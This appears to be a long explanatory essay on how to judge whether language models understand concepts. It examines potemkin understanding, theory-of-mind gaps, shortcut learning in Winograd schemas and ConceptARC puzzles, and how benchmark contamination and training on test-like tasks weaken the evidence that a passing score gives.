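A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person who thinks a haiku is 5-8-5, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each example was an instance of the concept. This test needs no answer key, since it compares the model only with itself. They added OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini to the models tested, and again doubled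 the rate of disagreement so that a score of 1 means no better than chance.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports an average incoherence score of 0.22, which means the models' answers contradicted each other about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had by far the highest scores, at 0.64 and 0.61. The lowest were 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which work through a problem at length before answering.

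Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 well, but not DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on only 2 per cent of its examples yet failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks. Its errors look more like consistent misunderstanding or consistent disagreement with the markers. The incoherence is also hard to reconcile with the formal argument, which assumes each model has a single function that always assigns the same value to the same string.

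A model can also be consistent without being right. In one item displayed by Stanford AIMS Lab, Claude 3.5 illustrated the pseudocertainty effect, a bias in which people treat a conditional outcome as if it were certain, with two games that it claimed both gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. But the second game gave a 75 per cent chance of reaching a stage where the prize was guaranteed, so the chance of winning was 75 per cent. Claude later accepted its own example as an instance of the bias, which counts as a correct answer.

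Several of the displayed examples also contain a sentence stating that they are, or are not, instances of the concept. If the models saw these texts in full, they could have achieved perfect consistency just by reading that sentence. The wording of the question may also have made models look less consistent than they were. GPT-4o wrote a sound counterexample to iterated dominance, a way of simplifying a game by removing inferior strategies, and then got the question about it wrong. Its text explained the concept correctly before giving the counterexample, so the question "Is the following an instance of the concept?" was perhaps ambiguous. Misreading the question could also explain why Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 for incoherence in game theory, slightly worse than guessing.

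The researchers also searched for potemkins automatically. They took questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly. The model then wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error and graded that. Every grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin.

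On average, the models disagreed with about 31 per cent of their own answers, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and they take either as a sign of misunderstanding. Errors that its grading misses would add to the total. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong.

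This reasoning is sound for answers that the model meant to be right, as long as the question it wrote has a clear answer. It is weaker for deliberately altered answers. A model that approved everything would mark every altered answer incorrectly and receive the same score as one that guessed, even if it had answered all the original questions correctly. The score would result from faulty marking and might not reflect how well the model understood second cousins.

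The two self-tests also rank the same models very differently. Gemini 2.0 was among the most consistent on its own examples, at 0.09, but had the highest rate on the automatic test, at 0.86. Claude 3.5 was one of the least consistent on its own examples but had the lowest automatic rate, at 0.36. If both tests measured a general incoherence in how models represent concepts, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the other.

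### Recognising a belief and using it

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) found a similar gap in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The study separated questions about what a character believes from questions that require using that belief. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, three fairly small models with public weights.

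The clearest results came from SimpleToM, a benchmark of two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important, such as a shopper who picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour. Each story comes with three questions, which ask whether the character knows about the problem, what the character will do next and whether that action is reasonable. Llama's overall score of 51.5 per cent obscures large differences between the three. It answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour and 26.2 per cent of those about reasonableness.

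Across the three models, the gap between recognising a mental state and using it ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on SimpleToM, but from −0.8 to 8.5 points on OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters. On a third benchmark, DynToM, Qwen was 7.3 points better at reasoning about how mental states change than at identifying them. A small gap can also mean that a model is weak at both. On OpenToM, Qwen and Llama got only around 40 per cent of the applied questions right. OpenToM has no matched pairs of questions like SimpleToM's, so its gap compares questions about attitudes with questions about beliefs.

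SimpleToM offers only two answers to each question, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Llama scored 28.9 per cent, which means it was choosing the wrong answer systematically. GPT-oss got only 3.1 per cent of the questions about reasonableness right. Saxena and colleagues describe a failure that would explain such scores, in which a model predicts behaviour from the facts of the situation instead of from what the character knows. For example, it might predict that the shopper will put the sour milk back, even though the shopper doesn't know it is sour. Queloz and Beckmann would treat this pattern of errors as a clue to what is going on inside the model.

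Saxena and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Combining the reminder with brief extra training on a related question brought it to 69.7 per cent. Showing the model the related question with its answer, without any training, produced 66.0 per cent, but accuracy on reasonableness fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

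They conclude that a standard test can understate what a model can do. That seems right, though on SimpleToM the improvement starts from well below chance. Llama would have gained about 21 points on behaviour by guessing instead of making its systematic error. Even with the reminder and the extra training, it answered only 51.7 per cent of all the applied questions correctly, which is about chance.

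The gains on OpenToM are harder to dismiss because its questions have more options. Qwen's accuracy on the applied questions rose from 38.0 to 66.5 per cent, and Llama's from 40.9 to 61.5, when the prompt included answered examples. But the examples may have included facts useful for the new question, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models already had the knowledge. Even with a table of the characters' mental states, overall accuracy on DynToM was 42.2 per cent for Qwen, 22.0 for Llama and 14.5 for GPT-oss.

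Saxena and colleagues also point out that some people with particular clinical profiles can identify what others believe but fail to use this to predict behaviour. So people can have this gap too, and *F*ₕ is larger than the haiku example suggests. How informative a test is depends on how common the gap is among those who take it. A question about beliefs can be a good guide to most adults' social understanding but almost no guide to Llama's.

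### Newer models and better tests

The evidence on potemkins is now old for this field. No replication of the experiment on models from 2026 appears to have been published, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether their gap persists in larger models. GPT-4o and its contemporaries failed 40 per cent of editing tasks, but current leading models may not fail at the same rate. Higher exam scores don't show that the gap has closed, because it is disputed whether such scores show understanding.

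Related work suggests that the problem may begin with the definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a technical term was used in the wrong context but were unreliable at judging definitions. They overlooked missing parts and rejected some correct definitions. The paper's explanation is that the models know a lot about the terms but only superficially grasp how they relate to one another. Mancoridis and colleagues set a different task, in which models had to write definitions and nearly always succeeded. Still, the unreliable judgments are a reason to be careful about treating a well-written definition as a keystone.

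*Agentic Large Language Models* places potemkins alongside the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Such a model may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. The book interprets these failures as signs that models' understanding in use is real but uneven. This view is more moderate than the word "potemkin", which implies a facade with nothing behind it. It also fits the results better, because a model with no understanding would not classify nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly.

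Benchmark designers could check for these gaps, but most of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed didn't compare models with people. A human baseline is not enough by itself, because a model can match the average human score on an exam and still lack abilities that people with that score nearly always have. Testers also have to measure those abilities in both groups. For the haiku, they would ask people and models that had correctly defined a haiku to complete a first line ending in "man". GPT-4o suggested "Old", which left the line three syllables short.

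## How can a system reach the right answer without the intended concept?

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and his owner believed he had taught the animal arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners unknowingly moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when he saw that movement.

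The questioner's movement was a shortcut, a feature that is very likely to predict the right answer on the items in a test but much less likely to do so across the whole domain that the test represents. For Hans, the domain was simple arithmetic, but the test covered only sums set by a visible person who knew the answer.

More questions of the same kind would expose a system that had memorised leaked answers, but not one that relied on a shortcut such as the cue about "always" and "never". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions. They add that researchers who study animals, education and language know of similar problems, so shortcuts may be common to all learning systems.

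### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with the Winograd schema challenge, which he tried to design so that systems couldn't pass it by using shortcuts. Its best-known item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", followed by a question about what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

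*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) defines a schema as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguous reference, which refers to a different thing in each sentence. Levesque thought that people needed common sense to resolve the reference, because the grammar allows either reading. For example, a reader may have to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small.

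The paired design blocks many shortcuts. The evaluator picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right about one sentence in the pair and wrong about the other, so it should score 50 per cent. So should a program that relies on any other clue that doesn't involve the changed word.

However, the pairing can't block clues in the changed word itself, so schema writers had to avoid these by hand. Levesque ruled out a pair in which women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out one in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast" or "slow", since words for racing cars and speed often appear together.

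Such clues were hard to avoid. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers found simple word associations in 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, or 13.6 per cent. In one, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, so a model can choose the roof without working out what the storm did.

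### From 58 to 97 per cent

For several years, hardly any program did much better than chance. Then large language models arrived, and scores rose quickly.

| Date | System | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entry in the challenge's only competition | 60 related pronoun problems | 58% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | Standard 273 sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on similar sentences | Standard 273 sentences | 90.1% |
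| 2020 | GPT-3, without such training | Standard 273 sentences | 88.3% |
| 2021 | Best models on SuperGLUE | A different set of schemas | about 97% |

People scored 92 per cent on a large part of the standard set and 96 per cent on the SuperGLUE schemas, so the models had roughly caught up.

The 37 sentences with obvious associations can't alone explain GPT-3's score. A model that got all of them right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57 per cent. GPT-3 must have answered at least 86 per cent of those 236 correctly.

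The models may have used associations that the people checking the sentences had missed. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sports car that passes a mail truck "because it was going faster". A model that has learned to associate sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness will correctly identify what "it" refers to, and will also be right if "slower" replaces "faster". Mitchell writes that many of the SuperGLUE schemas allow correlations like this.

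Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to remove these clues on a large scale. They paid online workers to write a new set of about 44,000 sentences, called WinoGrande, and used a language model to help find and discard the ones that were too easy. Models scored much lower on what remained, but within about two years the best ones reached around 90 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. This could reflect real progress, or larger models could have found clues that the filter was too simple to detect.

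The filter also damaged the paired design, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the sentences in the filtered set had lost their partner. When other researchers tested models only on complete pairs and required both answers to be right, the models did much worse than people. This test is much stricter, because a model that ignores the changed word and gives the same answer both times gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs.

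Even so, scoring by pairs would miss the sports car shortcut, which gives the right answer to both sentences. To catch it, a tester would need a sentence for which the association gives the wrong answer, such as "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster."

### What the designers concluded

Some people had expected this outcome. In an email to Davis in February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would inspire clever techniques for solving schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student would probably find a way to do it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

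Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's organisers, agree with the critics. They had assumed that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do. They now think this was a mistake, and in 2022 they saw little evidence that language models could reliably reason with common sense. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for the choice. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing on ethics or crafts such as knitting.

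Kocijan and colleagues also cite a study by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the high scores on lenient scoring, leftover clues and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models' scores fell significantly. But Kocijan's team acknowledges that the study concentrated on models with extra training for the task, and that its conclusions don't extend to models like GPT-3. The case against GPT-3's score is therefore weaker, although the schemas had been on the web for years before OpenAI trained the model.

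It is also possible that the models had some of the right knowledge but could use it only to interpret pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a model might "know" that small objects fit into large containers when it interprets a sentence about a trophy, but not when it does anything else. Such a model would resemble those in the previous section that could define a haiku but not write one. A score on Winograd schemas can't distinguish such limited knowledge from pure word association, because both produce the same answers.

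### Asking for the rule

Asking a model for its rule as well as its answer gives more information. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The puzzles are similar to those in ARC-AGI-1, a well-known benchmark of abstract reasoning, but easier.

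Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9 that stood for colours, while in the image version the models saw the colours themselves. The researchers also varied how much o3 could reason before answering, and whether the models could use tools, meaning write and run Python code.

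In text with medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, Gemini 66.0 per cent and Claude 60.2 per cent. People had solved 73 per cent in an earlier study, so o3 had slightly surpassed them. (Claude's score would have been 72.5 per cent if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.)

The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. A "correct-intended" rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. A "correct-unintended" rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. When four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

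In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person wrote exactly that, and o3 gave an equivalent rule about the middle item of a list. Claude's rule was instead to take the digits that appeared least often, put them in ascending order and choose the second, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fitted every demonstration and produced the right answer, so the researchers classified it as correct-unintended.

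Three invented rows show how the two rules can agree and then come apart:

| Row of colours | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, grey, cyan | 3, 5, 8 | Grey (5) | Grey (5) |
| Blue, yellow, blue | 1, 4, 1 | Yellow (4) | Yellow (4) |
| Grey, green, cyan | 5, 3, 8 | Green (3) | Grey (5) |

The third row contains the same colours as the first, in a different order. Claude gives the same answer even though the middle colour has changed, because its rule ignores position. A person looking at the colours would be unlikely to think of this rule, since nobody would say that grey comes before cyan.

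In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated the intended rule. Gemini sorted the objects by size, used the colour digits to break ties, and removed the first two. That fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't even fit the demonstrations.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

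Beger and colleagues classified rules from all three models in the condition with medium effort and tools. The table covers only the puzzles that each model, or the people, solved in that condition. The models worked from text and the people from images.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
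| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 and Gemini gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 per cent of their correct answers, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The human figure is uncertain because, for nearly a fifth of their correct answers, people gave no rule or one too vague to classify. The figure would be about 9 per cent if those answers divided in the same way as the rest, and 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's, if all of them relied on an unintended or incorrect rule. The second case seems unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7 per cent.

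The difference between people and models also depends on what they saw. People saw colours rather than digits, so they couldn't have used the order of the digits. Nobody has tested whether people given the digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that others had cited high scores on the same digit grids as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that they are challenging that inference. Digit grids are a fair way to test the inference, but the comparison with people would still be fairer if both had used the same format.

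A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used. The researchers compared the stated rules with the answers, and they matched more than 90 per cent of the time in every condition. A match is reassuring when the answer is wrong, because a mistaken rule is unlikely to predict the same mistake by coincidence. It is weaker evidence when the answer is right, as in the puzzle about the middle colour, where both rules lead to the correct answer and a match doesn't establish which one Claude followed.

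The models were also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran a subset of 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times on only about 55 per cent of them. The overall proportions were stable, so the study is better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

### Right rules with wrong answers

With images, the scores were much lower. Without tools, o3 solved only 5.6 per cent of the puzzles at medium effort. With tools, it solved 29.2 per cent but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of them. Many of its failures came from misreading the images, for example by getting the grid size wrong. Such errors affected about half of o3's answers and more than three-quarters of Gemini's.

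A score can therefore give too much credit on some puzzles and too little on others. The table shows the study's results as percentages of all 480 puzzles, again for medium effort with tools. The last two columns show these two kinds of error.

| | Solved | Stated the intended rule | Solved without stating it | Stated it but didn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 20.6 | 2.3 |
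| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 8.8 | 19.6 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 10.4 |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate models' abilities in text and underestimate them in images. This is true of o3 and Gemini, but Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it solved the puzzle, even in text. It did as well as o3 at stating the rule, although its accuracy was about 20 points lower. Formatting errors would account for about four of those points.

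Counting the stated rule as well as the answer also changes the comparison with people. With text input and tools, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but it both solved the puzzle and stated the intended rule in only 55 per cent of cases. People did both in at least 54 per cent of cases, and in about 67 per cent if their unclassified rules were like the rest.

The type of puzzle also made a large difference. When o3 worked from images, it came within 8 points of people on counting puzzles, which often have small, simple answers. On puzzles that required removing stray marks and reproducing everything else, it was 66 points behind. A model may correctly identify what to remove and still make a mistake redrawing a large grid.

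### When an unintended rule works

One could argue that an unintended rule is still a kind of understanding. A few demonstrations always fit more than one rule, and the intended rule is just the one the designers preferred. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they note that AI can usefully find patterns people would miss, for example in protein sequences. But they claim that the models often lack humanlike abstractions, which matter if people are to work with the models and follow their explanations.

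Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, discusses programs that imitate intelligent behaviour with "cheap tricks". He rejects both the idea that intelligence is just a bag of tricks and the idea that behaviour is too weak a standard. He cares about the behaviour itself, what it depends on and how a system can achieve it.

The objection is persuasive for some of the rules. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated an area as outside if it connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues call this a substitute for the concept of containment, but a mathematician might well define "outside" the same way. Another puzzle was to extract one copy of a repeating pattern. After setting aside the background colour, o3 looked for the shortest block that would recreate the whole pattern when repeated. The researchers say this rule has no relation to the intended concept. That seems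 too harsh, because the rule is close to what "one copy of a repeating pattern" means.

The objection is much weaker for rules about the colour digits. Claude's rule for the middle colour depends on which digit happens to stand for which colour, so Claude, like Queloz and Beckmann's stenographer, found structure in the notation. If someone renumbered the colours, the puzzle would look the same to a person, but the rule could give a different answer.

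The study also found that unintended rules are less reliable. When o3 stated the intended rule in text, it solved the puzzle about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. The corresponding figures were 95 and 54 per cent for Gemini, and 77 and 36 per cent for Claude. Part of the gap may be because models use unintended rules more often on harder puzzles. But even if understanding is judged only by behaviour, a rule that fits every demonstration and then fails on the next grid about half the time is a poor candidate for it.

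These figures also give a likelihood ratio for a single correct answer. On all the puzzles where o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule, it still gave the correct answer about 49 per cent of the time. The ratio is therefore 0.96/0.49, or about 2, which counts as anecdotal evidence on the conventional scale that o3 had found the intended rule.

More test grids would catch some shortcuts, but not all. In one puzzle, the task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, presumably because the shapes on top hid parts of the one at the bottom. This rule would have worked on every test grid. It would fail if a shape higher up had large gaps in it, but the tester would have to think of that case and draw a grid for it.

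An often easier test is to change something unrelated to the concept. Beger and colleagues haven't analysed the rules of newer models, but in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2 they replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as ? and &. The model's average score over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 23 to 15 per cent. They conclude that training on puzzles in the usual format has made such models too dependent on the digits.

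That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 may also read a grid of punctuation marks less accurately than a grid of digits. A tester could separate these explanations by running each puzzle several times, keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for. A model that ignores the order of the digits should solve roughly the same puzzles every time.

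## What does a pass show once a system has been trained on the test or on tests like it?

If GPT-5.2 depended on the usual digits because it had trained on many puzzles in that format, that training gave it an advantage on the test even if it had seen none of the test's items. Other models have seen the items themselves. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data, is hard to avoid because developers train on text from the web and researchers publish their benchmarks there.

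### Leaked items, near copies and practice

In the contract-law test, a model without understanding had a 0.05 chance of passing, and the likelihood ratio was 19. Now suppose there is a chance *c* that the items were in the training data and the model memorised the answers. A model without understanding then passes with a probability of

*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.05.

If *c* is 0.1, this comes to 0.145, the ratio falls to about 6.6, and the evaluator who began at 20 per cent would end at 62 per cent instead of 83. If *c* is 0.5, the ratio is only 1.8 and she would end at 31 per cent. A pass loses much of its weight even without proof of a leak, since a one-in-ten suspicion cuts the ratio by about two-thirds.

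Near copies are harder to quantify. The training data might contain the same legal case as the test with different names, so the model has to recognise the case and adapt the answer. Such a copy may still help nearly as much as an exact leak. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which masked, altered or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain. There is also no sharp line between a near copy and an ordinary textbook example.

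In the third case nothing leaks, but the developer trains the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions about law. This practice can change both probabilities in the ratio. Before practice, a model that understands contract law might pass only half the time because it often replies with an essay instead of a letter. The ratio is then 0.5/0.05, or 10. If practice teaches only the format, the ratio rises to 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a pass becomes better evidence of understanding. But if the model also learns how examiners tend to word wrong options, and 40 per cent of models without understanding now pass, the ratio drops to 2.4, even though the score looks the same as it would if the model had learned only the format.

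Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that this third practice is not malpractice. Closing the gap between predicting text and answering questions is a large part of a developer's job. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the first stage of training, and others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one whose model scores best on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) went further, selecting training documents for their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeping the top tenth of the text.

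*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) takes a harsher view. It calls heavy practice on a task "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to cheat on the evaluation. The disagreement is mostly about fairness, and the evaluator faces the same problem either way. Animal psychologists have long dealt with this problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that they interpret a successful trial in light of the animal's previous training and its familiarity with the set-up. A crow that opens a puzzle box at first sight has done something different from one that has already opened forty, even though neither has cheated.

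### Looking for leaks

A developer can search the training data for passages that match the test. The simplest search looks for identical strings of words. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), this search misses paraphrased items and datasets derived from the benchmark without copying it word for word.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The search looked for exact matches and near-duplicates, and also compared meaning. It checked instructions against problem statements but left out the reference answers, so it would have missed a text that contained a solution without the question. It would also have missed any test material the starting model had been trained on before this round.

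Outsiders usually can't run such a search. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no published figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it without access to the training data.

Testers can look for traces of a benchmark in a model's behaviour. If the order of the benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign about the same probability to every order, while one that has memorised it will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) turned this into a statistical test that worked on sets of only 1,000 questions. Its audit of four popular models found little evidence of pervasive contamination. But the test depends on the model having seen the questions in sequence,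 so it could miss a leak of shuffled or reworded questions.

An evaluator can also use only problems that appeared after the model's training data ended, such as those from a recent mathematics competition. This rules out exact leaks if the developer reports the date correctly and takes every later round of training into account. It doesn't rule out near copies, because competition problems often resemble older ones. A lower score on the new problems is also ambiguous, since that year's competition may have been harder.

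### Fresh twins of an old test

A stricter check is to write a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics. People wrote new problems in the same style without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, which eliminated about a third of the 2,108 drafts. The 1,205 problems that remained after further checks became GSM1k.

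Models could score lower on the new set because its problems were harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets in several ways. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

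The results are historical, since the models came from 2024 or earlier. The worst model scored 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on GSM8K, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (*r*² = 0.36), so memorisation probably contributed, though most of the variation had other causes.

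A model could be exposed to the items without depending on them. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 per cent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues think the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

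The new problems in GSM1k had to be as similar as possible to the old ones, so a model trained on ten thousand problems of this type would do well on both. GSM1k can therefore reveal that a model has memorised particular problems, but it can't distinguish understanding from a well-practised routine.

### Changed names and numbers

Researchers can also turn old problems into templates instead of writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with variables. In one problem, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, then buys a tube of balls, which brings her total to 62 toys. The solver must work out how many balls were in the tube. A program can fill this template with any name and any numbers that satisfy the equation. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests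 of 100 problems each.

The table shows some of the results. The figure after ± is the spread across the 50 tests.

| Model | Original problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 79.1% (±3.0) |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% (±2.9) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% (±3.4) |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 74.0% (±3.5) |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0% | 74.6% (±2.9) |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% (±1.9) |

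Mirzadeh and colleagues report that performance drops for all models, but Llama3-8b improved slightly and GPT-4o hardly changed. The other four scored clearly higher on the originals than on a typical new version, and for Gemma2-9b the difference was more than two and a half times the spread.

Changing only the names lowered scores much less than changing the numbers. We would expect this from a model that had memorised solutions, but also from one that was weak at arithmetic. The researchers chose numbers close to the original ranges, and they report that the models could still do the arithmetic. But in the template about Sophie's toys, the total was originally 62 and now ranges from 100 to nearly 500, so harder sums could explain part of the drop.

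GSM-Symbolic reports that accuracy fell by as much as 65 per cent when each maths problem included an extra clause that seemed relevant but made no difference to the answer. The paper concludes that the models imitate steps of reasoning from their training data and can't reason logically. The extra clause tests a narrower ability, telling which facts matter. The drop in accuracy is suggestive evidence of imitation, but it isn't evidence that the original problems leaked into the training data, because a model could fail in this way without having seen them.

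Neither study settles whether current models would still lose points on rewritten school problems. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent on GSM8K, and in both studies the strongest models lost little or nothing. More recent evidence concerns other kinds of change. The GPT-5.2 experiment, for example, changed the puzzles' notation but left the underlying problems the same.

### The same practice for every model

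Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems starts from the third case. Evaluators can't find out how much practice each model has had, so the group gives every model more practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this to 56 models of very different sizes, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They described each model's accuracy *A* with the equation

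*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

Here *C* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *c*ₑ is the amount at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* is the score from guessing and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage when both are trained with the same amount of computation. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and 19 points on GSM8K.

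The researchers then trained all the models on the same set of practice questions for each benchmark. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards *θ* was small and not statistically significant. They also recreated the gap by giving only some of the older models this kind of training. Those models outscored otherwise identical ones by roughly the same margin, and the lead disappeared once both groups were trained further on practice questions.

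Another experiment changed only the format. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school-level questions, not the ARC puzzles) usually score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead. Switching MMLU to the continuation format removed their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better largely because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more. The result is also evidence against leaked items being the main cause, because memorised answers should have helped in either format.

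The argument is less convincing for GSM8K. A model probably won't learn all the facts needed for MMLU from a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions, but it could well learn mathematics from 600,000 problems. In that case the models might score equally well after practice only because the weaker ones had caught up in mathematics.

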